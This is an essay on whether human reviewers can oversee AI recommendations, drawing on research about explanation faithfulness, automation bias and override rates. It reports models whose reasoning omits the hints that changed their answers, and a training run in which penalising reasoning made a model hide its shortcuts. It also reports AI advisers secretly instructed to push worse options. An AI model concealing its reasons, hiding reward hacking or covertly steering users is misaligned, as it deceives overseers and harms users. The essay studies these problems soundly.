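Suppose a model recommends continuing payments in 200 files, but switches to stopping them in 60 when researchers add a hint about a senior colleague's view. Its reasoning mentions the colleague in only 15 of those 60. If the hint caused every switch, the other 45 explanations omit a decisive factor. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the researchers also need to repeat the questions without the hint. If six answers change anyway, the hint probably caused only about 54 of the switches.

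*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports an early test of whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. Two models were given worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always "A". The models picked up the pattern and their accuracy fell. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion, but argued for the wrong answer on other grounds.

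*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) repeated the exercise with models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer, on average, when it left the hint out, so a reviewer could not assume that a longer explanation was more honest.

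Those models are now well out of date, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. The test also covers only the influences that researchers think to plant. Even if a model's explanations always disclose that it followed a senior colleague's hint, they may still leave out the influence of a postcode.

Training can also make explanations less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good grade without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its work. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

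Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run with a penalty on the reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The penalized run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released.

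A department could easily make a model's explanations less informative by training the model to change them. Suppose officials complain that the benefits model's explanations mention postcodes, and the department trains it to stop. The model may learn to leave postcodes out of its explanations while still relying on them. The explanations would then look fairer, but officials could no longer see that reliance. To fix the underlying problem, the department would have to test whether changing the postcode still changes the recommendation.

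### Do people decide better with explanations?

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the system reached its decision. If it cites a payslip, for example, the payslip is good evidence of earnings whether or not the system relied on it. Researchers have therefore also measured whether explanations improve people's decisions.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnoses with advice from an AI system and rewarded them for accuracy. Explanations made the students rely on the system more, which raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

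If those effects stayed the same for a system that is right 80% of the time, explanations would improve overall accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. A hospital might reasonably want that improvement, but it would come from doctors agreeing with the system more often. They would also miss more of the system's mistakes, which reviewers are there to catch.

Well-written explanations do not seem to help the reviewer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people received a language model's prediction either alone or with a written explanation. The explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy, however persuasive they were. Exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive ones may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

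*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 other evaluators screened 48 real proposals to reduce health inequalities. They passed or rejected each one using a fixed list of criteria, some factual and others requiring personal judgment. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 alone, or a recommendation with a written rationale.

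Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. Adding a rationale to the AI's recommendation did not significantly change how often evaluators followed it on factual criteria, but they followed it 12 points more often on criteria that called for judgment. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

It is harder to establish whether the evaluators decided well, because nobody knows for certain which proposals deserved to pass. The researchers used the judgments of four human experts as a benchmark. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later paper covering 3,002 decisions, found that both groups with AI did better than the group without it, but that the group given rationales did no better than the group given only recommendations.

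The 2026 version of the study was less favourable to rationales. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account by the consultancy Okoone, evaluators' decisions matched the AI's about 75% of the time whether or not it gave a rationale, compared with 54% when they worked without AI. Bare recommendations brought evaluators closer to the experts' judgments, but adding a rationale removed the improvement. Evaluators who read rationales passed fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but rejected "substantially" more that the experts would have passed.

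The two versions differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI. Adding the rationale did not improve decisions over the recommendation alone in either version. The rise in wrongful rejections is especially worrying for benefits decisions, where the equivalent mistake is stopping payments to someone entitled to them.

Lack and colleagues suggest why written reasoning might have this effect. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like something that thinks, so a reader can imagine handing a judgment over to it. She will do so only if she also believes it knows more than she does. Their argument is conceptual, and they say displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. They still conclude that people should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs, although they accept that chains of thought can improve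 accuracy and help with moderation.

### Explanations that reveal bias

The evidence is more encouraging for officials who want an explanation because they suspect discrimination. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants made lending decisions using an AI system's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to override the system when explanations revealed that it had penalised women or non-white borrowers.

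Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment tended to ask for the predictions and avoid the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, partly because the effect weakened when the explanations looked purely financial. Officials whose department rewards them for saving money may not read its explanations either.

An explanation can also draw a reviewer's attention to a suspicious factor without helping the reviewer find mistakes. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted factors relevant to the task. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. Overriding may still be right if the institution must never use gender, but the official needs to know that rule as well as the weight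 the system gave to gender.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness led to fairer parole decisions. The researchers simulated the recommendations and explanations so they could control how biased each recommendation was. A department usually does not know how biased its system is, so it would have to review the system before it could give officials explanations this informative.

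### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the system's answer. Describing how the system reached the answer is not enough, and in many tasks no explanation makes verification possible. Fok and Weld were trying to explain why people with AI advice so rarely do better than either they or the system would alone.

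In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the correct exit from a maze with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the system drew its route on the maze, people could quickly see whether the line crossed a wall. These drawings reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted on harder mazes but not on easy ones, because people could already check those with little effort.

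The effort needed to check a system's answer matters because people save effort where they can. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI system's work on a reading task by doing the task themselves or by studying the system's summary and explanation. The two methods were equally hard, and people tended to accept the system's answer without using either.

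Two explanations can be equally faithful to the model even if only one helps the reviewer find out whether the recommendation is wrong. Suppose the official has eighteen minutes but would need twenty-five to search three years of bank statements for wages. The explanation "regular undeclared earnings" does not shorten the search. With "Page 14, 3 March, £640, marked 'salary'", she can check the entry in a minute and reject the recommendation if page 14 shows something else.

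Most of the experiments fit this account. Rationales increased agreement with the AI on questions of judgment, such as whether a health project is promising, which an evaluator cannot verify from a written rationale. On factual criteria, however, Lane and colleagues found that evaluators who clicked more on the AI's recommendations to reject were more likely to override them, particularly when they had a rationale to examine. They may have checked the rationale and found mistakes, though people who already disagreed may simply have clicked more.

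*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises research that supports Fok and Weld more directly. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that language models' explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but that people were better at judging the answers when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

Other results suggest that explanations can help even when reviewers cannot verify the advice. Khanna's medical students made more correct diagnoses when good advice came with an explanation, whether or not they could verify it. Fok and Weld could reply that the explanation merely persuaded the students, and would have persuaded them of a wrong diagnosis too. That reply is strong if the aim is to catch errors, but weaker if the aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible with a system that is usually right.

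A study by Chen and colleagues (2023), which Lumbroso also discusses, raises a different difficulty for Fok and Weld's account. Weights on individual features did not help people, but with examples of similar cases, people and the system together did better than either alone. The case of an earlier claimant whose monthly deposits proved to be loan repayments does not verify anything about this claimant, but it gives the official a reason to call the sister. Fok and Weld's account still holds if "verify" includes gathering evidence that bears on the answer, but it is then a weaker claim.

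Easy checks can also mislead, because the system chooses what the official checks. The salary payment on page 14 may be real, while page 15 shows that the employer took it back the next day. Lumbroso proposes that every important choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it, stated so that somebody else can test it. For the claimant with the £200 deposits, the system might write, "Do not stop the payments if the sender is repaying a loan." The condition could be incomplete or made up, but the official can investigate it with one telephone call. The department can also test it by adding a loan agreement to the file and running the model again.

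When a system recommends stopping payments only because a claim resembles earlier frauds, the official reviewing it may have no specific fact to check. A fluent explanation of the resemblance would probably make her more willing to agree but no better at spotting a wrong recommendation.

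## How often do reviewers catch the system's errors?

An official who can check page 14 of a bank statement for a salary payment will probably notice if it isn't there. But reviewers also overrule the system when it is right, so it is harder to say whether they catch enough errors to be worth having.

### What a reviewer has to achieve

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to stop a claimant's payments, and let *a* be the share of the system's recommendations that are correct. The reviewer overrides a share *h* of the wrong recommendations and a share *f* of the correct ones. With only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision, and overriding a correct one always gives the wrong decision. The final accuracy is therefore:

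*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

The first term is the correct recommendations she leaves alone, and the second is the wrong ones she reverses. Without her, accuracy would be *a*. She improves on that only if (1 − *a*)*h* is greater than *af*, or in other words if:

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Suppose the benefits official catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 10% of the correct recommendations. If the system is right 90% of the time, then in 1,000 cases she corrects 60 of the 100 errors but overrides 90 of the 900 correct recommendations, and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. If the system is right only 60% of the time, she corrects 240 errors and overrides 60 correct recommendations, and accuracy rises to 78%. Her rate of catching errors is 6 times her rate of overriding correct recommendations, so she improves any system that is less than about 86% accurate. To improve a system that is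 99% accurate, she would need a ratio above 99, which means that if she still caught 60% of the errors, she would have to override fewer than about one in 165 correct recommendations.

A reviewer who overrides at random has a ratio of 1, so she improves a system only if it is wrong more than half the time. If she rejected 15% of the 90%-accurate system's recommendations, the same share as the official in the example, she would lower accuracy to 78%.

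The inequality weights all errors equally. Suppose instead that wrongly stopping a payment does five times as much harm as wrongly continuing one, and that the official reviews only recommendations to stop. In 1,000 cases, the 90% system would wrongly stop 100 payments, causing 500 units of harm. After her review, there are 40 wrongful stops and 90 wrongful continuations, which cause 290 units. Her review increases the number of errors but reduces the total harm. In general, the ratio she needs is *a*/(1 − *a*) multiplied by the harm of overturning a correct recommendation and divided by the harm of accepting a wrong one. In this example, the ratio is 9 × 1/5, or 1.8. If she reviewed recommendations to continue payments instead, she would need a ratio of 45.

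When a decision has more than two options, a reviewer can reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. A radiologist may see that a growth does not belong in the category the system suggests without knowing which category it does belong in. So *h* has to be the share of errors she replaces with the right answer. If she notices 60% of the errors but corrects only half of those, *h* is 0.3, and with the same *f* her review improves accuracy only if the system is less than 75% accurate. Where a decision has no single right answer, the calculation can't be done.

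### A system that fails while people are using it

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice when an AI system starts to malfunction. Each of 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, displayed with images of the sound, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that 90% were correct in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with images from a different recording as a further sign of malfunction.

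Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others first gave their own answer, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. Their first answers show how well people did without help.

In the first block, participants' final answers were 81% correct, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the system but less accurate than unassisted listeners. Their accuracy fell to 58% by the fourth block. Unassisted accuracy did not fall significantly across the blocks, so harder recordings do not explain the decline.

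These figures give some idea of *h* and *f*. Every recommendation in the fourth block was wrong, so participants, who were right 58% of the time, overrode 58% of the errors. In the first block, only one recommendation in ten was wrong. Accuracy fell to 81%, so participants must have overridden between 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how many caught the one error. Even if all of them caught it, the ratio of *h* to *f* was below 5, and they needed 9.

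Answering before seeing the system's recommendation did not help. In the fourth block, participants who did so gave correct final answers 52% of the time, about chance level, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system. Confidence in their first answers fell, although those answers were no less accurate, and trust in the system fell later.

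Only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 reported this.

The study has limits. Eighteen participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians, although experience made no difference to the results. The blocks always came in the same order, and the fourth combined two faults, so it is unclear which fault mattered more. Participants had no patient to examine, which may have made errors harder to catch than in practice. But other conditions may have made errors easier to catch, because participants had no queue of patients waiting and a real fault would probably be subtler than a system that is always wrong.

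*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a real case of clinicians using a failing system. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model to warn of sepsis before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the error rate hard to discover.

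### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports one of the clearest measurements of it in medicine. In the experiment, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks, and a supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

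| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On these rates, inexperienced radiologists would classify about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly, and moderately experienced ones about 64%. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70%, which only the very experienced group exceeded, at 71%. All three groups departed from roughly a fifth of the correct suggestions, so the inexperienced radiologists were overruling the system quite often rather than simply copying it, but in the wrong cases.

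The experiment probably exaggerates how much harm wrong suggestions do in a clinic. Sánchez points out that a system in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers in the experiment. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers also did not compare the results with those of radiologists working without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult to read even without a wrong suggestion.

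A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did make that comparison by having nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked alone and 23% when they saw the alarm. For moderately experienced readers, the figures were 60% and 47%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each group made only 30 readings per condition, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern by experience matches the one in mammography.

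Readers can also be misled when the system gives no warning. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. Readers typically detected 71% of these cancers when working alone but 39% with the AI, and they spent less time looking at the cancers when they used it. The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors. The result is still relevant to any reviewer who is reassured by the absence of a warning.

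Reviewers have similar trouble with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Knowing about AI doesn't seem to be enough protection. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

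### Physicians who could see the results

Reviewers might learn to catch a system's errors if they could see how their decisions turned out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

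The labels did not predict who would benefit from the drug. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians nevertheless treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness in each group on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

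The physicians' own treatment choices made the labels look right. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients received the drug. A physician could discover that the labels meant nothing only by limiting her comparison to the patients she had treated.

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated and could have noticed that they recovered as often as the treated patients.

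Following the labels may have been sensible, as Vinas and colleagues accept, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug and had no reason to think the classification was untested. Their ratings of effectiveness are harder to excuse, because they gave them after seeing all 60 results. The task was also artificial, and the researchers recruited participants online and took their word that they were doctors.

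Most reviewers get much worse feedback than this, because many of their mistakes never come to light.

### Giving good advice too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) found nearly the opposite of automation bias, in which reviewers trust the system too much. In the study, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's estimates and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The researchers scored the answers against the combined judgment of five specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

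The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the estimates made them more accurate when the system was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The radiologists had something useful to add, because the clinical history, which the system did not have, improved their accuracy.

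Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the system's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose that one patient in ten has a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 50%, while the system's estimate from the same shadow is 30%. She has already counted the shadow, so the system's lower estimate is, if anything, a reason to lower hers. Instead, she takes it as further evidence of disease because 30% is well above one in ten. If it were independent evidence and she gave it full weight, her estimate should rise to 79%. At the weight the researchers found, it rises to about 59%. In the experiment, system estimates between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates, on average, when they should have lowered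 them.

This result is compatible with automation bias in mammography. A reviewer can override too many correct recommendations and too few wrong ones at the same time, as the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did. Telling reviewers to trust the system more would reduce both *h* and *f*, and telling them to trust it less would raise both, so neither instruction helps them tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

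Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, cases are usually better left to the system alone or to a radiologist who has not seen its estimate. Even perfectly combining the system's estimate with the radiologist's own judgment would have raised the share of radiologists outperformed only modestly, from 78% to 86%. The system dates from 2019, and the researchers caution that the conclusion may not apply to generative AI.

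A trial with GPT-4, which is also well out of date, had a similar result on a more open-ended task. Sánchez reports that 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without the model. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, and the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians failed to benefit. They may have asked the wrong questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions.

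For a time the standard summary of such experiments was *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. These two results may be why later researchers describe the paper so differently. Vinas and colleagues cite it as evidence that people and AI achieve more together than separately, while Schlicker and colleagues cite it as evidence that human involvement can make a good system worse. The combination tended to gain when people were better than the system at the task and to lose when the system was better, roughly as the inequality predicts. The experiments all predate current models. Sánchez's review is much more recent, but it covers only medicine and does not average the results.

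### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the other one worked:

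1. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score.
2. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologist could see the score throughout but first read the image without the system's marks. For scores of 8 and above, she then turned on marks showing where the system had found something suspicious.
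4. She decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, or referred a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, her instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group (6.4 per thousand women) and 262 in the standard group (5.0 per thousand). The false-alarm rate was practically the same, and radiologists did 44% less reading with AI support. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

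Finding more cancers at screening is less impressive if many of them would never have caused harm, or if screening misses others that appear later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted the cancers that came to light between screenings or within two years, and found 1.55 per thousand women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the standard group. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer of these cancers with AI to 18% more. AI support was still not appreciably worse by the standard the researchers had set in advance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

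The trial used one AI system and 16 radiologists at a single reading centre, and it did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment. But it involved real patients, and biopsies or surgery confirmed the cancers, so it deserves more weight than a laboratory study with a few dozen participants.

The trial measured something different from the laboratory studies, however. It compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and had no group in which the system decided alone. It therefore shows that AI improved the radiologists' work, but not how much better they did than the system would have done alone. There is some reason to think they did do better. In earlier studies of the same version of the system, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If nobody had read the mammograms with lower scores, screening would have missed the remaining 10–13%.

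The radiologists also had a different task from the benefits official, who approves recommendations. For most mammograms, the system's score determined how many radiologists would read the image, and they searched all of it themselves. A radiologist read every mammogram, whatever its score, and no woman was sent for a biopsy unless a radiologist agreed to recall her. The system came closest to recommending a decision for the 1% of mammograms with the highest scores, where the radiologist needed a clear reason not to recall the woman.

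In another Swedish study, Karin Dembrower and colleagues gave the AI a more independent role, replacing one of the two radiologists with a system that read each mammogram separately. AuntMinnie reported that this arrangement performed about as well as two radiologists and produced fewer false alarms.

### What separates the good results from the bad

The results differ partly because the trial measured how many cancers the whole procedure found, while many of the experiments measured what happened when the system was wrong. A procedure can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Suppose a system marks 90% of cancers, and radiologists find 95% of those with the marks and 75% without them. Of the 10% that the system misses, they find 39% when they use it and 71% when they don't, as in the eye-tracking study. Radiologists would then find 89% of all cancers with the system and 75%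 without it, even though they had become much worse at catching its mistakes.

Reading the image first can't by itself explain the Swedish result, because half of Schlicker's participants also judged first and did no better. The Swedish radiologists then saw a circle around a particular spot, which they could examine again, whereas Schlicker's participants saw the word "normal" or "abnormal" and could check it only by repeating the judgment they had just made. Sánchez proposes that in medicine generally, AI helps most with narrow tasks in which its output is easy to check, which resembles Fok and Weld's account of explanations. Colonoscopy fits this pattern too. In a trial with 685 patients, a system that highlighted possible growths during the examination raised the share of patients in whom doctors found one from 40% to 55%.

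This is a hypothesis, since no study has varied these features one at a time, and there are exceptions. A mark is easy to check only for someone who can recognise what it marks. In the aneurysm study, false alarms misled inexperienced readers even though they also pointed to a particular place.

Relying on AI help may also weaken the skills a reviewer needs when the system fails. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish centres in which experienced doctors performed colonoscopies without AI before and after it came into routine use. They found growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

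The Swedish radiologists also read every mammogram, including those the system rated safe, so they could catch both its false alarms and the cancers it missed. The official who reviews recommendations to stop payments sees only the claims the model has flagged. She can correct false alarms, but she can't find the cases the model missed, however carefully she works.

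## When should the reviewer's judgment prevail over the system's?

Suppose the benefits system is right in 90% of cases, the official working alone is right in 75%, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 300 times, and the system will be right in 225 of those, so the odds are three to one that the official is wrong when she disagrees. Accuracy falls if she overrides the system whenever they disagree, as the override inequality predicts, but if she always gives way, the department gets the same decisions it would have had without her.

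Researchers hope for complementarity, in which a person and a system together do better than either alone. But as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out, they can measure it only afterwards, against known correct answers. A department that achieved it last year has a reason to keep its officials involved, but an official cannot use that result to decide whether to follow the system or their own judgment on the next claim.

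### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Preemptionism is the view that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended it for human authorities, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out a version for AI systems that are demonstrably more reliable than their users. On this view, an official who suspects that the £200 is a loan repayment should set her suspicion aside once such a system has classed it as wages.

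The main argument for preemptionism is the authority's track record. If the system is right more often than the official, any compromise between its judgment and hers will lower accuracy. With the figures above, an official who followed her own view in a random half of their disagreements would be right 82.5% of the time instead of 90%.

This argument assumes that she cannot tell her better judgments from her worse ones. Suppose that in 100 of the 1,000 cases she phones someone who knows the facts, and is then right 98% of the time. When she disagrees with the system in these cases, she is right about 84% of the time. If she follows her own view in all 100 and the system in the rest, she makes about eight more correct decisions than if she always followed the system.

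Lange raises three objections to preemptionism, each of which he thinks is more serious for AI than for human experts. First, no authority considers everything. A user cannot see which facts an opaque system took into account, and its good record encourages her to assume that it included the ones she knows about. Second, deference can keep people relying on a bad authority. Human experts sometimes reveal their failings by hesitating or contradicting themselves, and Lange thinks AI systems lack such signs. This is truer of a system that gives only a score than of a language model, which can express doubt, although the doubt it expresses may not match its errors. Third, a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis has no reasons at all.

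A preemptionist can reply that a system's track record already reflects the facts it tends to miss, and that a doctor can remember her reasons without acting on them. The first reply works in the average case, but not when an official knows that the system lacked a particular fact about the claimant.

Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which the system's output is one reason among others. He turns it into a rule. The user should withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds, and otherwise defer:

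1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The first three conditions resemble the evidence that Goldman's novice uses to judge experts, while the fourth depends on what the user knows about the case. The rule is more deferential than the phrase "one reason among others" suggests. If the official reads the same file as the system and merely thinks the deposits look like a loan, none of the conditions applies, because her 75% reliability is not comparable to the system's. She should therefore defer, as a preemptionist would advise.

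When the fourth condition does apply, she has to weigh her evidence against a recommendation whose reasoning she cannot reconstruct. Suppose recommendations like this one are right 80% of the time, so the odds that the £200 is wages are 4:1. The claimant's sister says it is a loan repayment. If sisters say this in 90% of the cases where it is true and 15% of those where it is false, her statement is six times as likely if the money is a loan repayment. The odds of wages fall to 4:6, or a 40% chance, so the recommendation is now more likely wrong than right.

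But if the file contained a letter in which the sister said the same thing, the 80% may already reflect her account. The official would then be counting it twice, much as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment counted the same X-ray twice. The official cannot tell from the score how much weight the letter received. Her judgment has a stronger basis when it rests on evidence the system could not have had, such as a bank document the sister sent this morning.

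### The argument for binding the reviewer

The case for letting the official override the system based on her best evidence depends on her knowing when her judgment is good. Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people are bad at this. They mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow AI advice least when it would help them most.

Reviewers can lower accuracy by deferring to the system only when a claim seems hard, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 claims, 800 are easy, and the official and the system each get 95% of those right. On the 200 hard claims, the system is right 80% of the time and the official 55%. She plans to follow the system whenever a claim seems hard, which would be sensible if she could recognise hard claims. But if 120 of the 200 seem easy to her and she decides those herself, she will make about 30 more mistakes than if she had always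 deferred.

Himmelreich concludes that people who recognise this weakness should commit themselves in advance to defer to the system, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. If they do not, Himmelreich argues, third parties may do it for them. For example, a department could remove the official's power to override the system on certain kinds of claim. Himmelreich limits the argument to some situations, so the disagreement with Lange is largely about which ones.

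Some evidence conflicts with the claim that advice helps most in hard cases. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without an automated detection tool. The six most skilled readers became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it. Six people are too few to settle this, but a rule for all reviewers would also apply to those who are better than the system at hard cases.

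The argument is also weaker when the reviewer has information that the system lacks. In the standard example, which the psychologist Paul Meehl described in the 1950s, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that he has broken his leg. A reviewer can see that the formula no longer applies without being good at judging how difficult cases are. An official could commit to deferring to the system unless she has a document newer than its data, and that exception would not depend on how hard the claim seemed. The risk is that officials will apply the exception too broadly. Treating a claimant's nervous voice as decisive new evidence, for example, would bring back the problem that the commitment was meant to solve.

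A commitment to accept every recommendation is more dangerous when a system fails without warning. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with heart sounds, following such a rule would have raised physicians' accuracy by 9 percentage points while the system worked and lowered it by 58 once the system had failed completely. On those two figures alone, always accepting is more accurate as long as total failures affect fewer than about 13% of cases. That supports Himmelreich more than one might expect. But the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that nobody else would notice the failure. A department that binds its officials to the rule therefore needs someone who can notice a failure and suspend it.

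A system can also pursue the wrong aim effectively. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, and they increased the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 87% of the people who consulted one of these advisers still called it helpful, and 79% of those who consulted another, which also used known influence tactics, said the same. A commitment to defer would have made these people's choices even worse, but most of them failed to notice the problem even when they were free to reject the advice.

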